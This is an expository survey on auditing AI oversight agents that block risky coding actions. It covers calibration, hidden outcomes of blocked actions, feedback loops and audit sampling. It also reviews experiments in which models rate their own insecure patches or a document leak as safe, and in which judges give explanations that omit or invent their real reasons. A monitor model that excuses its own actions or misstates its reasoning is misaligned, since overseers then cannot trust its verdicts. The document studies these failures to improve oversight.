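Once labels are available, the agent can use them to correct its predictions as well as to measure its errors. Ordinary calibration is too weak for this purpose, because an agent can be calibrated overall while underrating the danger of database commands and overrating that of file edits by the same amount. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration as a protection against discrimination. Multicalibration requires predictions to be approximately calibrated within every group on a list. The groups may overlap, and a group can be defined partly by the prediction itself, such as "database commands that the agent rated below 5%".

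In a simple version of the algorithm, $p(x)$ is the agent's probability that action $x$ is dangerous, $y$ is the label and $\alpha$ is the largest gap the developers will accept:

1. For each group $S$ on the list, use labelled cases to calculate the average gap $\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\,y - p(x) \mid x \in S\,]$.
2. If no gap is larger than $\alpha$ in either direction, stop.
3. Otherwise choose a group with a larger gap, add $\Delta$ to every prediction in it, and replace any result below 0 or above 1 with 0 or 1.
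4. Return to step 1.

Each patch reduces the average squared error. Within the group, the new squared error before any rounding to 0 or 1 is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-p-\Delta)^2 \mid S\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-p)^2 \mid S\big] - 2\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[\,y-p \mid S\,] + \Delta^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-p)^2 \mid S\big] - \Delta^2,$$

because $\mathbb{E}[\,y-p \mid S\,]$ is $\Delta$. Replacing a result below 0 or above 1 only moves it closer to the label. If every group contains at least a share $\gamma$ of all actions, each patch therefore lowers the overall squared error by more than $\gamma\alpha^2$. Squared error starts at 1 or less and cannot go below 0, so the algorithm must stop after fewer than $1/(\gamma\alpha^2)$ patches. With groups of at least 10% of actions and a tolerance of two percentage points, that is 25,000 patches. An agent whose squared error started at 0.014 would need at most 350.

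Suppose a tenth of the month's actions, 1,000 in all, came after the user had approved something similar. The agent predicted an average 2% chance of danger for these actions, but 50 of them, or 5%, were dangerous. The patch adds three percentage points to each prediction in the group. If the agent blocks anything above 6%, it will now block actions in this group that it previously rated between 3% and 6%. Raising the whole group relative to other actions can help the agent tell dangerous actions from harmless ones overall, but not within the group.

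The proof assumes that each gap is known exactly, but in practice the agent has to estimate it from labels. Measuring a 5% rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 475 labels from that group alone. If the agent tests 1,000 groups with no real bias at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 will appear biased by chance. Patching them would make its predictions worse, and the agent could detect this only with fresh labels it had not used in the tests.

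The guarantee also covers only the groups on the list, and these must be fairly large. An agent may discover a new group by reading its errors, but it needs new labels to check whether the pattern is real. A bias can remain after every patch if it affects a kind of case nobody has thought to describe, or blocked actions that were never labeled.

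## Theory and simulation of outcomes hidden by the agent's own decisions

Ordinary use can reveal an oversight agent's misses, because the actions it approves run and people may later find out whether they did harm. A blocked action never runs, so the agent's false alarms stay hidden unless someone looks for them.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues gave this problem its usual name in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). They studied bail, where a court must release a defendant to learn whether he would return for a hearing. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) describes the same problem in lending and hiring. A bank sees repayment only on the loans it makes, and an employer sees only the work of the people it hires.

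### Two sources with the same harm rate

Suppose two coding agents, A and B, each send 5,000 actions to an oversight agent, and 2% of each agent's actions are harmful. The oversight agent catches 90% of the harmful actions from both. It blocks 1% of A's harmless actions but 10% of B's, perhaps because B writes unusual-looking commands. For simplicity, assume that any harm done by an allowed action is discovered.

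| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions blocked | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 49 | 490 |
| Harmful actions allowed | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless actions allowed | 4,851 | 4,410 |
| Harm rate among allowed actions | 0.21% | 0.23% |
| Apparent harm rate if every block counts as a catch | 3.0% | 11.8% |

The agent cannot see the first two rows separately. It knows only that it blocked 139 actions from A and 580 from B. Among the allowed actions, 10 of 4,861 from A and 10 of 4,420 from B caused harm, so these outcomes do not reveal that the agent treats B unfairly. If it assumes every action it blocked was harmful, B appears about four times as dangerous as A.

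With $\theta$ for the true share of harmful actions and $F$ for the false-alarm rate, the apparent harm rate is

$$\theta + (1-\theta)F.$$

The agent's bias against B now counts as evidence against B. If the agent responds by lowering its threshold for B until it wrongly blocks 20% of B's harmless actions, B's apparent harm rate next month will be 21.6%, even though B has not changed. This is entrenchment, in which an error shapes later evidence so that the error persists or grows.

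The agent could instead assume that blocked actions are as harmless as allowed ones, but then nearly all its blocks would look like mistakes. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) observes that every method of filling in missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify. Without such assumptions, the agent can conclude from the record only that 0.2% to 3.0% of A's actions were harmful, and 0.2% to 11.8% of B's. These ranges overlap, so B could be more dangerous than A, equally dangerous or less dangerous.

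*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions that allow exact answers. The first is that, among cases with identical records, whether a case has a label is unrelated to what the label would be. This often fails in court because judges notice things that nobody writes down. An oversight agent can meet this condition more easily because developers can log everything it saw. The second condition, called overlap, is that every kind of case has some chance of getting a label. An agent that always blocks a certain kind of command violates this condition.

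Failing the second condition is enough to defeat the standard corrections. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that these corrections often fail even when the record contains everything relevant, and proposes using the consistency of expert decisions to help fill in the missing outcomes. That may be reasonable for experienced doctors, but a biased agent is also consistent, so treating its consistent blocks as correct would bring back the 11.8%.

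### How confidence survives without skill

In 1978, the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth published a model of how people come to trust their own poor judgment. They explain in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981) that people usually see what happens when they act on a favourable judgment, but rarely learn how the options they rejected would have turned out. For example, a manager sees how the people she hires perform but never learns how the rejected applicants would have done.

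The success rate among her hires depends partly on how well she judges applicants. It also depends on three things that have nothing to do with her judgment:

- The base rate is the share of all applicants who would do well. If it is 80%, a manager who hires at random will see 80% of her choices succeed.
- The selection ratio is the share of applicants she hires. Suppose half of all applicants would do well, and her ratings have a correlation of only 0.3 with performance. If both follow normal distributions, about 60% of her hires succeed when she takes the top half, and about 71% when she takes the top tenth.
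- The treatment effect is what being hired does to a person. If training rescues half of the hires who would otherwise have failed, the random manager's success rate rises from 80% to 90%.

Einhorn and Hogarth found a wide range of conditions in which people could become and remain overconfident in poor judgment. *Why don't they learn* adds that managers probably assume their rejections were correct, which gives them many decisions that only seem right.

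The base rate inflates an oversight agent's apparent accuracy even more. In the two-source example, 99.8% of the allowed actions turned out to be harmless. If the agent had blocked actions at random, 98% of those it allowed would have been harmless.

A person can find out more by experimenting, but experiments have drawbacks. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter who gives better service to customers he expects to tip well, but the good service itself may produce the tips. To test his judgment, he would have to serve some promising customers badly and some unpromising ones well, which might lose him money.

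Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, describe a wider class of problems that includes this one. An environment is "kind" if the cases people learn from match the cases they must later judge, and "wicked" if the two differ systematically. In one wicked environment, a New York physician diagnosed early typhoid by feeling patients' tongues, and his predictions came true because his hands spread the disease. When the mismatch is systematic, as it is with hidden outcomes, collecting more cases may not help.

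In the "hot stove" effect, another of their examples, people avoid an option after one bad experience with it and never learn that the experience was unusual. An oversight agent that blocks every schema change after one damages a database would be in the same position. Hogarth and colleagues also report that people who experienced simulated outcomes in a kind environment gave quite accurate answers to problems that people usually get wrong, so better feedback can sometimes fix what looks like poor reasoning. Researchers have since run a simulated hiring experiment on language models.

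### Apple tasting

Computer scientists study the same difficulty as "apple tasting", a problem that Helmbold, Littlestone and Long introduced in 1992. The learner finds out whether an apple is good only by biting it. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) describes a game between a learner and an adversary, which proceeds as follows:

1. The adversary presents a case.
2. The learner predicts 1 ("taste") or 0 ("leave").
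3. If it predicted 1, it sees the true label. If it predicted 0, it records a star in place of the label.

For an oversight agent, tasting means allowing the action. Mistakes include both wrongly allowing an action and wrongly blocking one, though the learner never sees the second kind. When some rule in a class fits every case, *Apple Tasting* (2023) defines the class as learnable if the expected number of mistakes grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the error rate falls towards zero.

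An agent that starts this game with a wrong belief can keep making the same mistake. Suppose it blocks every forced overwrite of shared code at a company where all of them are harmless. Every block is a mistake, but the agent gets no feedback, so its error rate on these actions stays at 100%. Helmbold and colleagues' algorithm STAP avoids this by tasting a random selection of the apples it would otherwise leave. If an agent allows a random 5% of the actions it would otherwise block, the first harmless overwrite will run after about twenty attempts on average. Allowing a smaller percentage is safer, but the agent takes longer to correct its error.

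*Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) puts STAP to practical use. A classifier predicts whether a rule of thumb agrees with an expert. The method asks the expert only when the classifier predicts disagreement, so wrong predictions of agreement go undetected. Some of the rule's outputs were much more common than others, so the researchers counted errors separately for each output and asked the expert more often when the imbalance was large. An oversight agent could do something similar for each type of command, so that common file edits do not use up all of its checks.

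Random choice also makes the agent harder to exploit. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* points out that if a learner never acts at random, an adversary who knows its algorithm can simulate the whole game in advance. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that can choose its next case from a fixed pool. This is closer to an agent reviewing its past decisions, but the learner still gets no feedback when it predicts 0.

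### Why an over-strict agent stays strict

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, prove a related result for a series of rules, each trained on the outcomes that earlier rules revealed. If the first rule is stricter than the best one, and no update ever allows a case that the previous rule would have rejected, then no later rule can be the best one. They call such updates non-exploring.

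Many ordinary learning methods behave this way because they change a rule only when it makes errors on the training data. An over-strict agent may make no such errors, because everything it allowed was harmless and its data contain none of the actions it blocked.

They also simulated a bank that wants at least 70% of its loans repaid. For each starting cutoff between 500 and 800, they drew 10,000 applicants' credit scores, trained a model on the repayments of those above the cutoff, and used the model to choose future borrowers. Starting cutoffs of 650 or higher led to essentially useless lending decisions, and more data did not help. Some lower cutoffs gave nearly optimal results. The model had to extrapolate to people below the cutoff and did so badly.

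Besides making non-exploring updates, a language model can read an old case and reason that the block was unnecessary. The proof therefore does not show that every self-reviewing agent will remain too strict, but the agent cannot check that reasoning without an outcome.

The evidence from ordinary use is also one-sided. Each harmful action that the agent allows gives it a reason to lower its threshold for blocking, but wrongly blocked actions rarely give it a reason to raise the threshold again. Over many rounds of review, an agent that learns only from known outcomes will probably become too strict.

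### Runaway feedback in predictive policing

Predictive policing software estimates where crime will occur so that police can patrol there. Officers then find more crime in the places they patrol, and their findings go back into the software. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this process for drug crime in Oakland, California, using PredPol's published algorithm.

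The researchers needed an estimate of drug use that did not come from the police, so they combined a national survey of drug use with a synthetic population built from census data, as HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* explains. The police data for 2010 and 2011 looked very different from this estimate, with 200 times more drug arrests in West Oakland and near International Boulevard than elsewhere, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016). The Markup (2021) reports that the algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighborhoods. When the researchers assumed that extra patrols would find extra crime, the algorithm sent police to the same places more and more often.

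The study was a simulation, and critics objected that PredPol does not predict drug crime and that people do not always take drugs at home. Lum replied that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession and that research finds most drug use happens indoors. She also argued that the feedback does not depend on the estimate of drug use. Even if the police data were representative at the start, they would become unrepresentative once the algorithm directed the patrols. This second reply matters more for an oversight agent, because it means that a fair starting record does not prevent later records from becoming biased.

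*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the mechanism with a simple model. A single officer covers areas A and B, and the software keeps only a count of the crimes found in each. An urn represents these counts, with one red ball for each crime found in A and one black ball for each found in B. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If he finds a crime there, he adds another ball of the same color. He finds crimes at the true local rate, which is a generous assumption.

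If both areas have the same crime rate, the urn does not settle at half and half. Its long-run composition is random and depends on the starting counts. If the rates differ even slightly, such as 10% in A and 11% in B, the officer eventually spends all his time in B. With $n_A$ red and $n_B$ black balls and crime rates $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, the chance that the next new ball is black is

$$\frac{n_B\lambda_B}{n_A\lambda_A + n_B\lambda_B}.$$

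This chance is 52.4% when B has 50% of the balls and 62.3% when B has 60%. The chance always exceeds B's current share, so the share keeps rising. At first, B gains because it has slightly more crime, and then because it receives more visits.

The result describes the very long run, which can take an extremely long time to reach when the rates are close. From large and equal starting counts, A's count would have to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion before B held 90% of the balls. The process is faster when old crimes drop out of the data, as they do in PredPol, because new ones then keep their influence. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn for 1,000 days, giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. They used the two areas of Oakland with the most drug crime. Based on the estimated rates, 56.7% of patrols should have gone to the busier area, but the urn sent nearly all of them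 there.

Counting crimes that residents report reduces the problem, since residents can call the police wherever the officer is. Ensign and colleagues stress that the urn model still settles on the wrong split of patrols, but by their formula the error becomes fairly small when reported and discovered crimes have equal weight. The busiest area gets about 60% of patrols when it should get 56.7%. The formula assumes that residents' reports reflect the true crime rate everywhere, which they probably do not. For an oversight agent, the closest equivalent is a user's complaint that a blocked command was harmless. Such complaints could be very useful if users of every source complain at about the same rate.

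Ensign and colleagues correct the remaining error by discarding some of the crimes officers discover. If the officer visits A on 90% of days and B on 10%, the software ignores 90% of the crimes he finds in A and 10% of those in B. It then keeps crimes from A at a rate of $0.9 \times 0.1 \times \lambda_A$ and from B at $0.1 \times 0.9 \times \lambda_B$, so the counts are proportional to the true rates. Alternatively, the software can keep every crime but weight it by the inverse of how often the officer visits that area. Survey statisticians call this Horvitz-Thompson estimation.

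The corrected urns settled close to the true rates. In 300 simulated runs of a year each, the researchers also corrected the data entering PredPol without changing the software. The uncorrected predictions varied widely between runs, while the corrected ones fluctuated around the right ratio.

The policing model applies most directly to an agent that examines only some actions closely and remembers the dangers it finds. Real oversight is harder in one respect, because every crime the officer finds in the model is real, while an agent that stores its blocks as confirmed threats will also store its false alarms. Reweighting the blocks by how often the agent inspected each source would not remove those false alarms.

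### Reviewing a random share of blocks

A company that uses several overseers can learn from comparing them. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants while a stricter judge releases 80. Lakkaraju and colleagues' contraction method starts with the lenient judge's 90 releases, whose outcomes are known. An algorithm removes the ten it ranks as riskiest, and the researchers compare failures among the remaining 80 with failures among the strict judge's 80. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops the same idea with instrumental variables, which use the random assignment to separate the effect of the judge from differences between defendants.

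A company could assign actions at random to a strict overseer and a lenient one, though the lenient one would let more harmful actions run. The company also wouldn't learn whether the actions that both would block are harmful. If both overseers use the same underlying model, these actions probably include many of B's harmless ones.

A more direct remedy is to have an independent reviewer, such as a security engineer, examine a random 5% of blocked actions without running them. In the two-source example, the reviewer would examine about 7 cases from A and 29 from B, and would find about 24 of the 29 harmless. Each reviewed case represents 20 blocks, so an estimated 480 of B's blocks were wrong, close to the true 490. The other five cases represent an estimated 100 harmful actions. Adding the 10 known misses gives B an estimated harm rate of 2.2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 4%, well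 below the apparent rate of 11.8%.

These few cases are enough because every false alarm is a blocked action, and the number of harmless allowed actions is already known. If two of A's seven cases prove harmless, the estimated false-alarm rates are 0.8% for A and 9.8% for B, and their 95% intervals do not overlap. Detecting smaller differences would require the larger audit samples calculated earlier. The review could also miss rare mistakes. If one misreading caused ten wrong blocks in the month, a 5% review would have about a 60% chance of missing all ten.

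The company may want to review some blocks more often than others. For example, reviewing 20% of A's blocks and 5% of B's would give about 28 cases from each. As in the uneven audits described earlier, each reviewed case then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. If $R$ is the set of reviewed blocks, $h_i$ is 1 when block $i$ proves harmless and 0 otherwise, and $q_i$ is the probability of choosing it for review, the estimated number of wrong blocks is

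$$\hat{W} = \sum_{i \in R} \frac{h_i}{q_i}.$$

Each of A's cases now counts five times and each of B's twenty times. Very small review probabilities make the estimate unstable. A harmless action with a one-in-a-thousand chance of review adds 1,000 to the estimate if the reviewer draws it, so the estimate can vary greatly from month to month.

All of this depends on the reviewer's independence. Suppose the reviewer is a language model that shares the agent's suspicion of B's commands and wrongly upholds half of the harmless blocks. Even if it reviewed all 719 blocks, the estimated harm rates would be 6.9% for B and 2.5% for A, and more reviews would make the company more confident in these wrong figures. If the reviewer shares the bias completely, it will uphold every block and return the original 11.8%, which will then appear to have independent support. Developers can test for shared bias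 by adding harmless actions with known answers to the review queue, but only for the kinds of bias they think to test.

### Letting some blocked actions run

When an action runs, its outcome does not depend on a reviewer's opinion. Kilbertus and colleagues show that a learner can approach the best rule using data from any "exploring" rule, meaning one that gives every kind of case some chance of acceptance. The learner must divide each outcome by the probability that its case was accepted, much as in the formula above. Accepting every $n$th case instead of choosing at random can also work, but a coding agent that discovered the schedule could exploit it.

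Deciding every defendant's bail by coin flip would be unethical, and Kilbertus and colleagues do not recommend it. One of their alternatives accepts every case that looks good and only some of the others. An oversight agent using this approach would approve every action that seemed safe and occasionally allow one it would otherwise block.

In the two-source example, letting 5% of blocked actions run would release about 36 actions, of which about nine would be harmful. The month's misses would rise from 20 to 29. A bank can accept some bad loans in exchange for information, but a company may never recover a deleted database. Developers could run risky actions in a disposable copy of the system, though a copy may not reveal every harm, such as a password sent to a real stranger. If they never let the most dangerous-looking actions run, the agent can't learn from outcomes whether it is right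 about those actions.

The company could also have a reviewer check the blocked actions first and run only those the reviewer considers harmless. A good reviewer would prevent most of the nine harmful releases. But actions that both the agent and the reviewer wrongly distrust would still never run, so any bias they share would remain hidden.

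## Experiments on how models judge their own decisions

The easiest way to review an agent's old verdicts is to have the same agent do it, but a model may judge its own work differently from others' work. Some researchers test this by keeping the work the same and changing how the conversation presents it. Others compare how a model judges its own work with how it judges equally good work from other models. The two methods give quite different results.

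### Rating the same action as one's own

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the baseline format, the user starts a new conversation by presenting an action and asking the model to rate it. In the "previous turn" format, the same action appears as something the model wrote earlier, and the user then asks for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model writes the action and rates it in one reply. The model had produced the action itself in some tests, while in others the researchers inserted someone else's work.

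The coding test gives the clearest result, because software tests showed which patches (proposed code changes) worked. The model rated each patch's correctness from 0 to 10. Its ratings separated working patches from failing ones with an AUROC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.99 at baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. When a working patch was paired with a failing one, the model ranked the failing patch higher in about 11 pairs out of 100 in the same-turn format, compared with one in 100 at baseline.

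If the model had simply added a point to every rating, the AUROC would not have changed. It fell because ratings of failing patches rose more than ratings of working ones. Under the bell-curve model used earlier,

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUROC}),$$

so discrimination dropped from about 3.3 to 2.0 in the previous-turn format and 1.7 in the same-turn format. Moving the threshold cannot repair a loss of this kind.

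The bias also affected judgments of safety. In one setting, hidden instructions in the surrounding files had led models to write insecure code, and a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the format presented it as its own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had leaked the document itself earlier. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason at greater length did not consistently reduce the bias.

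### Why fixed examples overstate a self-monitor

The bias was much weaker, and often absent, when the action presented as the model's own was really someone else's. Developers usually test a monitor on a fixed collection of examples, so their tests can miss the bias. Suppose a developer tests a monitor on 1,000 patches by various authors, finds that it separates good from bad almost perfectly, and lets it approve anything rated 7 or higher. In use, the monitor rates patches it has just written. A failing patch that it would have rated 5 in the test may now get a 7 and pass. The developer's estimate of the miss rate is then too low.

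Khullar and colleagues illustrate this with an AUROC of 0.99 on fixed examples, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 on a model's own patches. In that comparison, GPT-5 rated its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's, so part of the gap could come from the choice of rater. The drop from GPT-5's own baseline avoids this problem. The researchers also had models rate each other's patches, and ratings rose most when the rater and the author were the same model. One exception was a set of computer-use scenarios, where ratings shifted even though no rater had produced the actions.

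Telling a model in plain words that it wrote a patch had little effect, usually less than half a point out of ten, or 5% of the scale. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a somewhat larger effect in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then rate the selections from 1 to 7. Selections labelled "your own selection" averaged 4.9 and those labelled "another language model" averaged 4.5, regardless of who had made them. That gap is about 7% of the scale. Labels may matter more in questions of taste, where the judge has little other evidence.

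These models rated their own actions or choices, while an oversight agent would review its verdicts on another agent's actions. The closest parallel is an agent that gives a verdict and is then asked, in the same conversation, whether the verdict was right. A monthly review can avoid this by presenting each old case in a new conversation, as Khullar and colleagues suggest. Some experiments in which a model reviews an earlier verdict also vary whether that verdict is labeled with the model's own name or another name.

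### Preference for one's own writing

Self-attribution bias concerns one action presented in two ways, while self-preference concerns outputs by different authors. Khullar and colleagues describe two influential findings on self-preference from 2024. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing, and linked this ability to its preference for that writing. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri attributed the preference to familiarity, having found that models give higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning that the model can easily predict each next word. A model can easily predict its own text, so a judge could favour that text without recognising who wrote it.

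A judge might also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that, on questions with checkable answers, stronger models chose their own answers more often, largely because those answers were right. Judges still sometimes chose their own answers when they were wrong.

Even choosing a wrong answer of one's own does not prove favouritism. A judge that cannot solve a maths problem may have to guess between two solutions, and it will then pick its own about half the time. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, control for this by replacing the judge's bad answer with another model's equally bad answer to the same question. If $s(a, r)$ is the probability that the judge prefers answer $a$ to a better answer $r$, the favouritism on that question is

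$$s(\text{own bad answer},\, r) - s(\text{another model's bad answer},\, r).$$

They applied this control to four earlier studies, using mostly older models. On one set of everyday requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers an average of 37.6% of the vote, only 4.9 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the previously measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Some self-preference remained, including 22.9 points for Gemma 2 9B.

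Chae and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Their judges rated selections from a shared list, so no judge could recognise its own phrasing. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores, but the overall preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges whose ratings barely varied (at least 81% fell on two neighbouring scores).

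### Does capability reduce self-preference?

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, asked whether better models are fairer to others. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two outside models scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated answers within a quarter of a point of each other as equal. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones from others, seeing every pair in both orders. Let $\rho_{\text{own}}$ be the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times, and $\rho_{\text{other}}$ the share of pairs by two other models in which it chose a designated answer both times. The measure of bias is

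$$\beta = \rho_{\text{own}} - \rho_{\text{other}}.$$

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43%, so its $\beta$ was 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19%, compared with a baseline of 42%, so its $\beta$ was −0.23, indicating a bias against itself. Of the 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral.

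A model's ability to judge answers did not predict how fairly it judged its own. Of the thirteen models that could reliably pick the better of two answers when the difference was large, six clearly favoured themselves, four clearly favoured others and three were roughly neutral. The quality of a model's own answers had no clear relation to its bias either. A developer therefore cannot assume that upgrading the model will remove self-preference, and has to measure it in each new version.

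Some of what Yang and colleagues call self-preference could be an ordinary preference for a style. Their measure subtracts a baseline equal to half the share of baseline pairs in which the judge makes the same choice in both orders, since either answer in a pair can be the designated one. This corrects for judges that are swayed by order, but not for a judge that likes bulleted lists and also tends to write them. The measure also relies on two scoring models to decide which answers are equal in quality, although human experts agreed with the models' classification of pairs about 80% of the time on deliberately difficult cases.

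Asking the judge to reason first does not reliably reduce self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence of this once they applied their control, and Yang and colleagues found that reasoning sometimes made the bias slightly worse. Yang's team was more successful when they had judges choose a winner separately on accuracy, depth and three other qualities, then took a majority vote, which lowered the bias of four self-favouring models by an average of 31.5%.

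An oversight agent rarely compares two answers, so most of these numbers do not apply directly to it. The risk is greatest when the overseer and the coding agent are the same model, because the overseer will then review requests written in its own familiar style.

### Whether stored reasons explain a verdict

A decision record usually includes the agent's written reasons. A reviewer can use them to find out why a verdict went wrong only if they mention what actually influenced it.

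*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges disclose what influences their choices by attaching invented labels to pairs of answers and then swapping them. When one answer was dated 1950 and the other 2025, swapping the dates changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points on factual questions, yet its written reasons never mentioned the date. A date might reasonably matter to a factual answer, but it should hardly decide which of two stories is better. Swapping the dates on stories still moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, and its reasons never mentioned the date either. Qwen3 cited the date in 57% of its reasons on the factual questions, but admitting the influence did not remove it, and its choices still shifted by 32 points. The test used only 100 pairs of each kind, and most of the judges date from 2024.

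*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for factors that influence models' decisions in hiring, lending and university admissions without being mentioned in their explanations. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 decided 2,500 loan applications in two versions that differed in the applicant's religious affiliation. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed between versions, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion as a reason. In one example, the model called the applicant's debt too high when it rejected the application and acceptable when it approved the version with a sentence about religion, and either explanation would have looked sensible in a decision record.

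The best evidence in favour of stated reasons comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models to make decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide in a similar case, with and without its explanation. If $A_0$ is the accuracy of these predictions without the explanation and $A_1$ the accuracy with it, the share of errors that the explanation removes is

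$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

For example, raising accuracy from 80% to 86% removes 30% of the errors. The actual reductions ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped. They also helped more than explanations written by a different model that had made the same decision, even when that model was stronger. This suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decision-making that an outside observer lacks, which would help an agent reviewing its own record.

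But in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to drive on and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

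These results fit together if explanations tend to cover the main factors in a decision and leave out small ones. A bias of 3.7 points changes few decisions, so an explanation can omit it and still help a predictor. In an oversight agent, such a small bias could matter a great deal if it affected the rare actions that do serious harm, and the agent would not find it by reading the reasons it gave for past decisions.

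### Fluent explanations after an error

A reviewing agent may also write new explanations once it learns that a verdict was wrong. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) examined such explanations in a case study of six models. Each model read three students' answers to a question about happiness and matched them to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. In many sessions, Lee then revealed the true ages and asked the model to explain its choices.

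DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations. A form of the word "stereotype" appeared in 68 of its 114 explanations, compared with 18 of 96 for Claude Fable 5. Yet when the models saw the answers without any background, DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy (23%, where guessing would give 33%) and the highest average confidence (88%). Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time, with an average confidence of 67%.

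DeepSeek's language might be due to its making more mistakes. But GPT-4o made at least one mistake in 35 of 42 of these sessions, almost as many as DeepSeek's 39, and mentioned stereotypes in only 2 of its 114 explanations. How readily a model describes a bias seems to depend partly on its writing style. Each session was separate, so DeepSeek could not learn from its explanations, and a word count cannot show whether each one was accurate. The study also used only three pieces of writing, too few to show how common the problem is.

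In another condition, Lee tested a remedy that such an explanation might suggest by adding a sentence that told models to consider that writers adapt their style to their readers. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63% to 84%, but DeepSeek's showed no detectable change (23% before and 18% after), so telling a model about a bias was not always enough to correct it.

### Writing down the evidence first

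Stored reasons might be more useful if the agent recorded its evidence before reaching a verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five small models to compare summaries that carried misleading labels about their source, then revealed the correct labels. Models that gave a verdict and a short explanation changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases. In another version, models first wrote notes quoting the text, then scored the summaries using only those notes, which they could not edit. These models changed their verdict in 5% to 22% of cases.

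Part of the improvement may come from the note-taking judges declaring more ties, since a judge that declares a tie has no preference to reverse. With the labels hidden, they called 82% to 94% of near-identical pairs a tie, while the ordinary judges almost never did. Tapwal and colleagues also report no confidence intervals. Still, an overseer that quotes the command and the user's exact request before deciding leaves a record that someone else can check.

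### How a worker's account moves the threshold

The record also contains the supervised agent's account of its own work. As described earlier, Chen and colleagues found that longer accounts of the checks behind a restaurant recommendation made overseers more suspicious. Their September 2026 study kept the recommendation and customer reviews the same but used four versions of the account, ranging from none to one claiming that the agent had verified the requirement an incorrect recommendation violated.

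Qwen3-Next rejected 58% of correct recommendations in the first version and 96% in the last. The rates for the two Claude Opus models rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, and the trend in their rejections was not statistically significant. The review that exposed each planted error was always in view, so the experiment does not show whether a persuasive account could hide an error that is harder to see.

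The study does offer an unusual check on stated reasons. When the reviews did not name the restaurant, the overseers rejected 592 correct recommendations, and in about 60% of these cases they complained that they could not tell which restaurant a review was about. The researchers then added the names. If the complaints had fully explained those rejections, about 355 of them should have disappeared. The complaint disappeared completely, but wrong rejections fell by only 250, to 342. Rejections because nothing positively confirmed a requirement rose from roughly 65 to 165, so many overseers apparently kept their verdict and found another reason for it.

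For three of the five models, longer accounts still caused more wrong rejections after the reviews had names. Gemma 3's wrong rejection rate rose from 5% to 30%. A developer who fixed only what the overseers complained about would have removed a real fault in the display but not this bias.

### Changing one feature and asking again

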